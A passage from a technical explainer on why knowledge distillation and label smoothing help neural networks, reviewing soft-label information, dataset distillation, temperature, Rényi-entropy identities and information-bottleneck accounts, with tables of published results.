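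A theorem in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) avoids the double counting. It assumes S possible inputs, K classes and a teacher whose probabilities are exactly right. If the student sees n inputs, each with a class drawn from the teacher's distribution, its error shrinks like √(SK/n). If it sees the full soft labels, its error shrinks like S/n. With 1,000 possible inputs, ten classes and 100,000 examples, these are about 0.32 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. One soft label gives all the class probabilities for its input, whereas a student with hard labels has to estimate them from repeated draws. The theorem doesn't cover generalisation from one input to another, which is the main thing a neural network has to do.

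### Information about the other classes

If a label can include only a little extra information, which kind is most useful? Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, study labels that mix a hard label with some other distribution r, and ask how far the result s is from the true class probabilities p. If y is the class in the hard label, the divergence splits into two parts:

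D(p‖s) = (1 − p_y) D(p′‖r′) + D₂(p_y‖s_y)

Here p′ and r′ are the distributions over the remaining classes, rescaled to sum to 1, and D₂ is the divergence when the classes are grouped into "y" and "not y". The first part depends only on how r divides its probability among the other classes. Adjusting the mixing weight can reduce the second part to zero, whatever r is. The extra supervision therefore doesn't need to include any confidence in the labelled class.

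Suppose that (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) is the true distribution for the car photograph. The smoothed label (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) is 0.064 bits away from it. Of this, 0.053 bits come from giving the lorry and the carrot equal probability. The other 0.011 bits come from giving the car too much probability, and are the only part that a better α could remove.

Sugiyama and Uchida tested a form of supervision that takes very little effort to provide. On eight datasets, they kept 0.9 of the probability on the hard label and gave the other 0.1 to the most likely other class, or split it between the two most likely other classes. With 500 to 10,000 training examples, both versions beat hard labels, uniform smoothing and self-distillation on every dataset. Only the complete true probabilities did better. Naming two other classes generally worked better on the four image datasets, and naming one worked as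 well or better on the remaining four.

These results measure the value of correct information, because the extra classes came from the same network that the experimenters used as the truth. The experimenters also drew each hard label at random from that network's probabilities. When the draw produced an unlikely class, the "most likely other class" was the best answer, so part of the gain may come from correcting bad labels. The theory also fits the experiment poorly, because the divergence is infinite when a class that is merely unlikely is given zero probability, and both versions do this to most classes.

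### Soft labels in very small training sets

If soft labels hold more usable information, a student should need fewer examples. Research on dataset distillation has tested this, partly by accident. Dataset distillation, which is a different task from knowledge distillation, compresses a training set into a few images per class, often synthetic ones. Most leading methods attach a teacher's soft labels to these images.

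Qin and colleagues put soft labels on random ImageNet photographs instead of synthetic images. With ten photographs per class, a student reached 23.9% accuracy, against 3.9% with hard labels. A leading method that used synthetic images, with 300 soft labels per image for differently altered copies, reached 21.3%. Random photographs labelled the same way reached 25.8%. On TinyImageNet, soft labels improved accuracy about as much as six times more images would, not counting the data used by the teacher.

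They also ran a version of the missing-digit experiment. Removing all images of a class lowered the student's accuracy only a little if the labels of other images still included probabilities for that class. Keeping the images but deleting those probabilities lowered accuracy much more, and with one training image per class, the student never recognised that class.

*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of supervision on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of a student trained on 50 images per class.

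| Images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | A soft label for every altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| Photographs of the best difficulty | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| The most difficult photographs | 7.0% | 44.1% | 58.2% |
| Synthetic images (SRe2L) | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |

Training on the full dataset with the same amount of computation gave 62.5%. With hard labels, the choice of photographs changed the result by 31 points. With one soft label per image it changed the result by less than 5 points, and with repeated labels by about 1. Soft labels seem to give a student much of what it would otherwise have to learn from well-chosen images.

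*Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) confirms that random images with soft labels beat a family of synthetic methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but they lost on TinyImageNet and on ImageWoof, whose classes are hard to tell apart. Soft labels can also be worse than hard ones. In *CaO2* (2025), a student trained on one synthetic image for each of ten ImageNet classes reached 31.8% accuracy with hard labels and 22.6% with soft ones. With 50 images per class, it reached 74.2% with hard labels and 83.9% with soft ones. This may be because the best teacher depends on the size of the training set. Qin and colleagues found that labels from a half-trained teacher often work better when there are very few images.

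Soft labels reduce the number of images needed, but *Hard Labels In!* (2025) notes that the labels often take up more storage than the images. At 15,456 bits each, 300 labels for one image take up about 0.58 megabytes.

### Labels for examples the student never saw

Soft labels can also hold information unrelated to the task. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher until it had memorised a set of random inputs with randomly assigned classes. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of these inputs and tested them on the rest. Because the data contain no pattern, students trained on hard labels can do no better than chance on this test. Students trained on soft labels did better than chance, and in some settings they classified every test input correctly.

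The simplest case, with two classes and a linear teacher, makes the mechanism clear. The teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the d numbers that make up an input. Each logit gives the student one linear equation in the teacher's d weights, and d equations are normally enough to find them all. The student can then compute the teacher's answer for any input. If the student sees a share ρ of the teacher's n examples, full recovery requires two things:

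- ρn must be at least d, so that there are enough equations.
- n must be below about 2d, the most random labels that a large linear teacher can memorise.

With d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, this predicts full recovery for n between 2,000 and about 3,200. In the experiment, the range was roughly 2,020 to 3,140. If the teacher has memorised 2,500 random labels, a student trained on its soft labels for 2,000 of those examples can recover nearly all of the other 500 labels. Each of those labels is a coin flip, so the soft labels have passed on almost 500 bits about examples outside the student's training set. With fewer examples, the student recovers the missing labels only partly.

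Soft labels from larger networks can also leak what the teacher memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová trained GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Students of the same design, trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences, classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences correctly. These tasks are artificial, and it is unclear how much leaks when a teacher learns from ordinary data, though language models can also pass hidden traits to one another through training data.

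The temperature τ controls how much information soft labels leak. As τ approaches 0, they turn into hard labels and the leak stops. At very high temperatures, they become uniform and hold no information.

More information about the teacher can make the student worse. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again from 0 after 112. They stopped training some teachers after these had memorised their training sums but before they had learned the general rule. At temperature τ = 10, students of these teachers could answer sums that the teachers had memorised but the students had never seen. Like their teachers, they failed on sums outside the teachers' training set. At τ = 0.1, where the labels were almost hard, students with enough examples learned the rule and outperformed their teachers.

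## Does the gain come from softer targets or from what the teacher says about wrong classes?

A teacher's label is softer than a hard label, and it also ranks the wrong classes. For a photograph of a car, it gives "lorry" a higher probability than "carrot". Hinton and colleagues credited the success of distillation to this ranking, which researchers call dark knowledge. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) argue that the softness matters at least as much. They describe distillation as label smoothing in which a teacher supplies the distribution.

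### Distillation as learned label smoothing

Yuan and colleagues first tested teachers that were less accurate than their students and so should have had little to teach them. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, MobileNet-v2 reaches 68.4% accuracy and ResNet-18 reaches 75.9%. With MobileNet-v2 as its teacher, ResNet-18 reached 77.3%. Two networks stronger than ResNet-18 also gained 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points from weaker teachers.

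They also tried a ResNet-18 teacher that had trained for only one epoch and classified 15.5% of test images correctly. MobileNet-v2 reached 70.7% with this teacher and 71.1% with a fully trained one, so the weak teacher produced 85% of the normal gain. Results on TinyImageNet were less consistent. A teacher with 9.4% accuracy produced 71% of the normal gain for MobileNet-v2, but only 22% for ShuffleNet-v2, another small network.

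Their explanation compares the two loss functions. Both add a term to the ordinary hard-label loss that pulls the model's predictions towards a second distribution. In distillation that distribution is the teacher's output, and in label smoothing it is uniform, so smoothing amounts to distillation from a "virtual teacher" that gives every class the same probability. A high temperature also brings a real teacher's labels closer to uniform, so even a very inaccurate teacher would then regularise its student as smoothing does.

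If that is right, a teacher that contains no information about class similarity should work too. Yuan and colleagues designed one by hand. It assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the others. They then softened these labels with a temperature of 20 or more. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

| Student | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Hand-made teacher | Real teacher |
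|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 71.05 |
| ShuffleNet-v2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.15 | 79.07 | 79.22 | 78.84 |

A student can evidently get a gain of this size without any ranking of the wrong classes. It is less clear that real teachers work the same way. The one-epoch teacher was right fifteen times as often as chance, so it had probably already learned roughly which classes look alike.

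The hand-made teacher trains the student to be more confident than ordinary smoothing does. With 100 classes and τ = 20, its label is almost uniform, with 1.6% for the correct class and 0.99% for each of the others. But training also divides the student's logits by 20, so the student matches this label only when its ordinary output gives 99% to the correct class. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the target is 90.1%. Softer targets are therefore unlikely to explain the hand-made teacher's advantage on the two smallest networks.

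### Does distillation make the student less confident?

Label smoothing always pushes a network's output towards the uniform distribution, and so towards higher entropy. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, points out that distillation pushes the output towards the teacher's entropy, which may be lower than the student would have reached alone.

Sultan tested this on four text tasks. The teacher was the language model BERT, and the student was DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. For each method, he searched over learning rates, training lengths and values of α, and kept the temperature at 1. The table gives the average entropy of the student's output on test examples and the student's accuracy in per cent.

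| Task (number of classes) | Entropy: hard | Entropy: smoothed | Entropy: distilled | Accuracy: hard | Accuracy: smoothed | Accuracy: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (2) | 0.112 | 0.690 | 0.055 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (2) | 0.142 | 0.675 | 0.121 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Is a film review positive? (2) | 0.110 | 0.445 | 0.059 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
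| Does one sentence imply another? (3) | 0.270 | 0.810 | 0.189 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 |

Smoothing raised the entropy on every task and distillation lowered it. When both models were trained on hard labels, BERT was more confident than DistilBERT on all four tasks, and DistilBERT seems to have become more confident by learning from BERT. When Sultan had DistilBERT teach BERT instead, BERT's entropy rose on three of the four tasks, but by much less than with smoothing.

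Sultan ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence. The paraphrase test has 1,725 examples, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the gain from distillation was 1.0 points. The entropy result is more secure because, as he notes, a single clear case of distillation lowering entropy is enough to refute the claim that distillation is always a form of uniform smoothing.

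The size of the contrast may still be misleading. If the entropies are in natural-log units, as is usual, the maximum for two classes is 0.693, and the smoothed network's entropy on the paraphrase task was very close to that. In that case, the search must have picked extremely heavy smoothing.

Sultan takes the results as support for the older view that distillation transfers knowledge. But three of his tasks have only two classes, so each example has a single wrong class and the teacher can't rank one wrong class above another. On these tasks, the teacher can add only its confidence in each example. Any gain must come from that confidence or from regularisation, not from dark knowledge in Hinton's sense.

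### What temperature changes

At τ = 1, Yuan and colleagues' comparison is exact, and distillation is label smoothing with a different distribution for each example. The strength of the smoothing depends on the teacher, and a very confident teacher barely smooths the labels.

This may be why the direction of the effect on entropy varies at τ = 1. In *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, Zheng and Yang (2024) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found the opposite of Sultan's result. Distillation at τ = 1 clearly raised the entropy of the network's outputs compared with hard labels, but distillation at τ = 4 lowered it well below the hard-label level.

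A higher temperature softens the teacher's labels but can still produce a more confident student, because distillation normally softens the student's output by the same amount and the two effects cancel. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's label for the car photograph is (0.703, 0.223, 0.074). A student whose softened output matches this label has an ordinary output of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.52 bits. If the student matched the label without softening its own output, its ordinary output would have an entropy of 1.12 bits.

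Zheng and Yang call this second procedure transformed teacher matching, and they prove exactly how it differs from ordinary distillation. The difference involves Rényi entropy, a family of uncertainty measures that includes ordinary entropy as a special case. For an order γ other than 1, it is

H_γ(q) = (1/(1 − γ)) log₂ Σₖ qₖ^γ

As the order γ approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy. Orders below 1 give more weight to improbable classes. The teacher's label for the car has an ordinary entropy of 0.52 bits, but its Rényi entropy of order 1/2 is 0.86 bits.

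The proof starts from the fact that dividing logits by τ is equivalent to raising the probabilities to the power γ = 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1:

qₖ^τ = qₖ^γ / Σⱼ qⱼ^γ

(On the left, τ marks the temperature, as before. On the right, γ is a true power.) Substituting this into the cross-entropy gives

H(p^τ, q^τ) = γ H(p^τ, q) + log₂ Σⱼ qⱼ^γ

By the definition above, the last term is (1 − γ) H_γ(q). Multiplying through by τ and rearranging leaves

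H(p^τ, q) = τ H(p^τ, q^τ) − (τ − 1) H_{1/τ}(q)

For the half-trained network with output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at τ = 2, the left-hand side is 1.15 bits and the right-hand side is 2 × 1.288 − 1.425 ≈ 1.15 bits.

Transformed teacher matching is therefore ordinary distillation plus a reward for Rényi entropy in the student's output. When the two methods use corresponding weights, the reward is ατ(τ − 1) H_{1/τ}(q), which is zero at τ = 1. It works much like the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues, which rewards Shannon entropy.

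The identity, applied in reverse, shows that ordinary distillation at τ > 1 is per-example smoothing towards the softened teacher plus a *penalty* on the student's entropy. This explains how distillation can have the opposite effect to smoothing. Yuan and colleagues are right about the form of the loss at τ = 1, but their comparison fails at the high temperatures they use to explain their own results.

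The softness of the student's predictions still matters, though. Zheng and Yang compared ordinary distillation with transformed teacher matching on 13 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, averaging three or five runs for each. Ordinary distillation beat hard labels by an average of 2.4 points. Transformed teacher matching beat ordinary distillation on every pair, by 0.1 to 2.8 points and 1.3 on average. On the three pairs where they tracked entropy during training, with τ = 4 and matching weights, transformed teacher matching always gave students with much higher entropy.

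Both procedures use the same teachers, so the extra gain does not come from a better teacher. Some of it may come from tuning. Zheng and Yang tuned the temperature and weight of their method for each pair, but they may not have done so for ordinary distillation. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (Luong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scores as Zheng and Yang for ordinary distillation on four of these pairs, using a fixed temperature of 4.

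### Equal softness, different content

The opposite test keeps the labels equally soft but changes what they convey about the wrong classes. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) includes such a test for students with the same architecture as their teachers. It leaves the teacher's highest probability in place and randomly shuffles the rest. This doesn't change the label's entropy, but the label no longer reliably indicates which classes are similar.

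Distillation might help only by giving doubtful examples less weight, because when the teacher is unsure of the correct class, its label pulls that class's logit up less strongly. To test this, Furlanello and colleagues also trained students on hard labels, which leave out the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, and weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability.

According to *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), tests by Furlanello and colleagues showed that destroying the structure among the wrong classes removes most of the benefit of distillation. A follow-up on CIFAR-10, *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020), cast doubt on the idea that distillation helps by weighting examples according to the teacher's confidence. Such weighting beat ordinary training, but so did shuffling the weights among the examples in a batch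 and using random weights. The benefit of weighting therefore did not come from the teacher's judgement of individual examples.

Ullah and Khojasteh's own subject is how to stop competitors from copying a classifier by training a student on its outputs. Their students see only the probabilities that the teacher returns, without true labels, and match them at a temperature of 1. Before testing a defence, they measured what happens when the teacher simply softens its outputs:

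| Dataset | Teacher's usual probability for all wrong classes together | Temperature | Change in student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6% | 4 | +4.7 points |
| TinyImageNet | 0.04% | 4 | +1.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Less than 0.0001% | 10 | −5.2 points |

After softening, the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 teachers both had a median top probability of 0.42, yet the softened labels helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that softening helps only if it reveals useful structure in the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes. The TinyImageNet result fits this, since its teacher falls between the other two.

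The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of content, because the datasets differ in other ways. The labels are not even equally soft. With a top probability of 0.42, the remaining 0.58 is spread over 99 classes in CIFAR-100 and only 9 in CIFAR-10. The top class is then about 72 times as probable as an average wrong class in CIFAR-100, but only 6.5 times in CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 labels indicate the right answer much less clearly. A better test would soften one teacher's labels on one dataset and then scramble some of them.

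Their defence shows more directly that the probabilities of wrong classes can matter a lot. It changes the teacher's output in the way that should harm a student most, without changing which class comes first. Students lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10, and did far worse than students who had seen only the teacher's top class. Because the defence chooses probabilities to do the most damage, this doesn't measure how much a normal teacher's ranking helps.

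### Entropy that carries no useful information

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) uses mixup to challenge the idea that only a label's softness matters, regardless of where its entropy comes from. The student trains on blended pairs of images, which are labelled by a teacher trained only on unblended images.

The mutual information between teacher and student has a lower bound that grows with the entropy of the teacher's output. Medina and colleagues argue that blended images raise this entropy by confusing the teacher, so the bound rises without giving the student anything more to learn. To measure the confusion, they average the teacher's outputs for the two original images, weighted as in the blend, and compute the KL divergence from this average to the teacher's output for the blend. They then divide the divergence by the entropy of the output for the blend.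 For nearly even blends on CIFAR-100, this ratio exceeds 1, which they interpret as confusion dominating the teacher's signal.

The general point is sound, but the ratio can exceed 1, so it can't be the share of entropy that is due to confusion. It can also be high when the teacher is too confident. Suppose a picture is half car and half lorry, and the teacher outputs (0.99, 0.01, 0). If the teacher was certain about both original pictures, the divergence is about 2.3 bits, while the output's entropy is only 0.08 bits.

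The students did well despite these labels. A small MobileNet taught by ConvNeXt-Large, a strong image network, reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ordinary distillation and 86.3% with distillation on blended images. Mixup without a teacher gave 81.1%. Medina and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the student's output changing more smoothly between images than the teacher's. Softening the targets further by raising the temperature from 2 to 10 lowered accuracy to 85.4%. With a weak teacher, distillation on blended images was no better than mixup alone.

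Luong and colleagues argue that a fixed temperature gives some examples too much entropy and others too little. On CIFAR-100, one temperature produced labels with entropies from around 2 up to 4.5 in natural-log units, where the uniform distribution has 4.6. Their method gives each example its own temperature:

τᵢ = (the teacher's largest logit for example i) / ρ

where ρ is a constant. The student gets its own temperature for each example from a similar rule. Confident labels get more softening and doubtful ones less, which makes their entropies much more alike. The rule does depend on the logits being centred near zero, because adding the same number to every logit changes τᵢ but not the teacher's ordinary probabilities.

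To motivate the method, they selected the 5% of training examples with the lowest-entropy labels. Raising the temperature for these examples from 4 to 5 improved the student by 0.2 to 0.7 points on all four pairs of networks they tested. Using hard labels for these examples instead also improved the student on all four pairs, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Since both softer and harder labels helped, the experiment gives little reason to think that the problem was a lack of entropy.

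### How much of the gain can each explanation claim?

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, come closest to measuring the shares. They built artificial teachers that each keep only part of what a real one provides:

- The "confidence only" teacher keeps the real teacher's probability for the correct class on each example and divides the rest equally.
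- The "similarity only" teacher gives every example of a class the same label, based on how similar the classes are in the real teacher's last layer.

The teacher and student were ResNets with 56 and 20 layers on CIFAR-100, and with 152 and 50 layers on ImageNet. For each kind of label, the table gives the average accuracy over four runs and the share of distillation's full gain that it achieved.

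| Labels | CIFAR-100 | Share of gain | ImageNet | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 72.51% | 0% | 76.34% | 0% |
| Uniform smoothing | 73.87% | 40% | 76.83% | 43% |
| Similarity only | 74.30% | 52% | 76.95% | 53% |
| Confidence only | 75.08% | 75% | 77.00% | 57% |
| Confidence and similarity | 75.24% | 80% | 77.17% | 72% |
| Full teacher | 75.94% | 100% | 77.49% | 100% |

Softening every label by the same amount thus accounts for about two fifths of the gain on both datasets. Varying the amount with the teacher's confidence in each example raises this to three quarters on CIFAR-100 but less than three fifths on ImageNet. The rest, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 43% on ImageNet, appears only when the label also distinguishes between the wrong classes. These differences are several times larger than variation between runs would explain. However, the effects overlap, so how much each change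 seems to contribute depends on the order in which they are added.

Most of the wrong classes contribute little. Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's largest probabilities, 25 out of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 500 out of 1,000 on ImageNet, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. Students trained on these labels did slightly better than students trained on the teacher's full labels, which suggests that the smallest probabilities are mostly noise.

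The split also depends on the task. Tang and colleagues generated artificial data with 50 classes in ten groups and varied how similar the classes within a group were. When the classes were unrelated, a student reached 38.5% accuracy with hard labels, 56.0% with the full teacher and 57.1% with confidence only. Similarity-only labels still gave 51.9%. There was no similarity to convey, so regularisation must have produced much of the gain. At the highest similarity tested, the full teacher gave 57.7%, similarity only 57.2% and confidence only 56.3%.

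These results are hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' hand-made teacher, which did about as well as real ones without any information about individual examples or wrong classes. One possible explanation is that ordinary distillation doesn't get the full benefit of a real teacher. Zheng and Yang got better results from the same teachers by changing only how the student matched them, so a hand-made teacher that equals ordinary distillation may still help the student less than a real teacher could.

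## Does label smoothing help by discarding information about the input?

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, uniform smoothing achieved about two fifths of distillation's gain, even though a smoothed label holds the same information as a hard one. One proposed explanation is that smoothing makes the network discard information about the input. Photographs contain many details unrelated to their class, such as the background and the lighting. A network that discards these details can't memorise them, so it may do better on new photographs.

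### What is the information bottleneck?

The idea goes back to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, who wanted a way to define the relevant part of a signal. A recording of speech takes far more bits than a transcript, but someone who cares only about the words loses nothing by keeping just the transcript. In general, let Y be the thing to predict, and let T be a summary computed from the input X, possibly with some randomness. The best summary minimises

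I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The objective penalises each bit that T keeps about the input and rewards each bit about Y with weight β. A closely related version maximises T's information about Y while allowing T at most r bits about the input. Plotting that maximum against r gives the bottleneck curve.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the curve has a simple shape when every input has exactly one label, as in ordinary classification. By the data processing inequality, T can't hold more information about the label than about the input. It also can't hold more than H(Y), the entropy of the label. The best summaries reach the lower of these limits, so the curve rises by one bit for every bit of r until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat.

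With ten equally common classes, the corner lies at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A summary at the corner contains only the class. Summaries further right on the flat part also include irrelevant detail, while those on the slope have lost some information about the class.

### Why might compression improve accuracy?

A learner can measure I(T;Y) only on its training examples, and the true value may be lower. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, bound the difference. If T has |T| possible values and its definition doesn't depend on the n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

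(3|T| + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n)

plus a much smaller term. The bound is tighter for summaries with fewer values, but it is loose. With ten values, ten classes, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it comes to 2.29 in natural-log units. The information itself can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, so the guarantee is almost empty for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

Another of their theorems covers summaries that the learner chooses using the training examples. Its bound on the error in the training estimate shrinks as T depends less on X, and reaches zero when the two are independent. This is the main formal reason to expect compression to help, but it concerns only how reliable the estimate is. If a summary ignores its input, the estimate is perfectly reliable, but the summary carries no information about the label. The theorem also assumes a finite set of inputs, and a simplified version of the bound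 grows with the square root of their number. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for photographs, because there are vastly more possible photographs than training examples.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, bound a more useful quantity, the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. They assume finitely many possible inputs and networks, which holds on a digital computer, and a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks unless someone caps it. Let T be the output of some hidden layer, and call the layers up to that point the encoder. If the encoder doesn't depend on the training data, the gap is at most roughly

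√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Normally the training set S shapes the encoder too, and the bound becomes

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S) + 1) / n)

The new term measures how much the encoder depends on its training set. Without it, the bound would be false, because an encoder could memorise the class of every training image and assign all other images to arbitrary classes. Its output would hold at most log₂ K bits about the image, so the encoder would compress strongly but be useless on new images.

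Two details of this result matter for label smoothing. First, the bound contains I(X;T|Y), the information T carries about the input beyond its class, rather than the total I(X;T). Second, when T is the network's final output, the bound contains only the encoder term, so compressing the output does not improve the bound.

### How is label smoothing a bottleneck?

Kudo treats the network's predicted label Ŷ, drawn at random from its output q, as the summary T. The argument builds on the link between smoothing and the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues. Both reward the network for fitting the true class y and pull its output towards the uniform distribution u, but smoothing uses D(u‖q) and the confidence penalty uses the reverse. For one example, the confidence penalty's loss is, up to a constant,

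−log q_y + β D(q‖u)

One more change leads to the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Mutual information is hard to compute in a large network, so their method minimises an upper bound on the bottleneck objective. For one example, the loss is

−E[log c(y|T)] + β D(p(T|x)‖r)

Here E is the average over random draws of T, c is a classifier that predicts the label from T, and r is a fixed distribution. The divergence averaged over all inputs equals I(X;T) plus the divergence from the average distribution of T to r, so it is at least I(X;T).

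Let T be the predicted label, let r be uniform, and let c(y|T) be 1 if T = y and 0 otherwise. The average of c(y|T) over draws of T is q_y, so the confidence penalty's first term is −log E[c(y|T)]. Swapping the logarithm and the average in that term gives the variational loss.

This swap changes the loss greatly. If c gives probability 1 to the class T it receives, the variational loss is infinite for any softmax output, because every wrong class has some probability and contributes the logarithm of zero. The loss is finite if c instead gives probability 0.9 to the class it receives and 0.05 to each of the other two. For the half-trained network with output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), taking the logarithm after averaging then gives 0.84 bits, and taking it before averaging gives 1.82 bits. Kudo claims only that the three methods are qualitatively similar, in that each balances fitting the label against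 staying close to r.

The main theorem doesn't rely on this similarity. It makes two assumptions:

- No input appears in the training set with two different labels.
- The network is flexible enough to produce any output distribution for each training input.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the label, and the two assumptions let the network achieve this on every training example.
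2. A smoothed label depends only on the class. Once the class is known, the output reveals nothing more about the input, so I(X;Ŷ|Y) = 0.
3. It follows that I(X;Ŷ) = I(Y;Ŷ), which puts the output on the slope of the bottleneck curve.
4. At α = 0 the output is the class itself and holds H(Y) bits, and at α = 1 it is uniform and holds none. The information changes continuously with α, so varying α traces the whole slope.

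For ten equally common classes, the numbers are:

| α | Probability of the correct class | Probability of each other class | I(X;Ŷ) in bits | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.32 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 2.60 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 100% |

At α = 0.1, the output has an entropy of 0.72 bits once the class is known, so 3.32 − 0.72 = 2.60 bits remain.

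Smoothing can reach points on the curve that the usual bottleneck objective can't. On the slope, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are equal, so the objective is (1 − β) times their common value. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that every β above 1 therefore selects the corner, and every β below 1 selects a summary with no information. They confirmed this on handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy hidden layer of two units. Varying the weight on compression gave only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, or a single cluster for everything.

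### What did the experiments show?

Kudo first checked the theorem on training data, using a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a small network combining convolutions with a transformer, trained on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower photographs in 102 classes. For all ten values of α tested, from 0 to 0.9, the solutions were on the theoretical curve. These calculations are exact because Ŷ takes only a few values. The result confirms that networks can fit their smoothed training labels, but it isn't evidence about new images.

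The theorem fails when people disagree about an image. Kudo used the human judgments in CIFAR-10H and directly optimised a table of output probabilities instead of a network. Some tables kept more information about the human labels than label smoothing did, while keeping the same amount of information about the images. Kudo argues that this happens because uniform smoothing ignores the similarity between classes.

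This kind of disagreement is probably common. Most benchmarks satisfy the theorem's assumption only because they record one label per image, and another person could have labeled many of the images differently.

Two further experiments examined the network's internal representations. The first used CIFAR-10 images partly covered by randomly chosen handwritten digits. The digit is unrelated to the object in the photograph, so an ideal classifier would ignore it. Kudo trained networks to recognise the objects, then trained new classifiers to identify the digit from the networks' last hidden layer. These classifiers did significantly worse when the original network had used label smoothing, so smoothing had removed irrelevant information from that layer.

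However, smoothing did not significantly improve accuracy on the objects themselves in Kudo's five runs of this experiment. Kudo suggests that the training settings, which suited hard labels, may have hidden a benefit.

The other experiment used information that is related to the class but redundant. Each image contained one complete handwritten digit and 12 random fragments of the same digit. The fragments give clues to the class, but they add nothing if the complete digit is visible. Heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction showed that the network trained on hard labels used the fragments. The network trained with α = 0.1 mostly used the complete digit alone. The digit 1 was an exception. Its heat maps spread over the whole image, and smoothing spread them further. Kudo's explanation is that a straight line could be either a complete 1 or a fragment, so the network has to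 check that there are no curves anywhere.

Accuracy rose only from 97.99% to 98.05%. If the test set had the usual 10,000 images, the difference is six images, well within sampling error. In both experiments, smoothing changed which information the network used but had little or no effect on accuracy.

### Can this compression explain the gain?

The main difficulty is that compressing the output can't change which class the network picks for a training image. In the table for ten classes, the correct class has the highest probability for every α below 1, even when the output holds only 0.05 bits about the input. Any gain on new images must come from the internal features the network learns, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kudo acknowledges this gap and notes that a network could in principle compress its output while keeping redundant detail in its hidden layers.

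The theorem's reduction from 3.32 to 2.60 bits also applies only to a single random draw from the output, which classifiers don't normally make. The full list of probabilities still identifies the class exactly, so it holds at least 3.32 bits. By the data processing inequality, every hidden layer must hold at least as much.

All of the missing 0.72 bits are information about the class. At the optimum, I(X;Ŷ|Y) is zero with both hard and smoothed labels, so there is no irrelevant detail for smoothing to remove. A network that fits hard labels perfectly is already at the corner of the curve, where it keeps all the information about the class and nothing else, and smoothing moves it down the slope.

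Kudo answers that the corner is optimal only on the training data, and that further compression may help on new data by narrowing the gap that Shamir and colleagues bound. Their bound only weakly supports this. If a network reproduces its labels on every input, smoothing with α = 0.1 makes its outputs vary 10% less from one input to another. This lowers the bound by at most 10%, while the information about the class falls by 22%.

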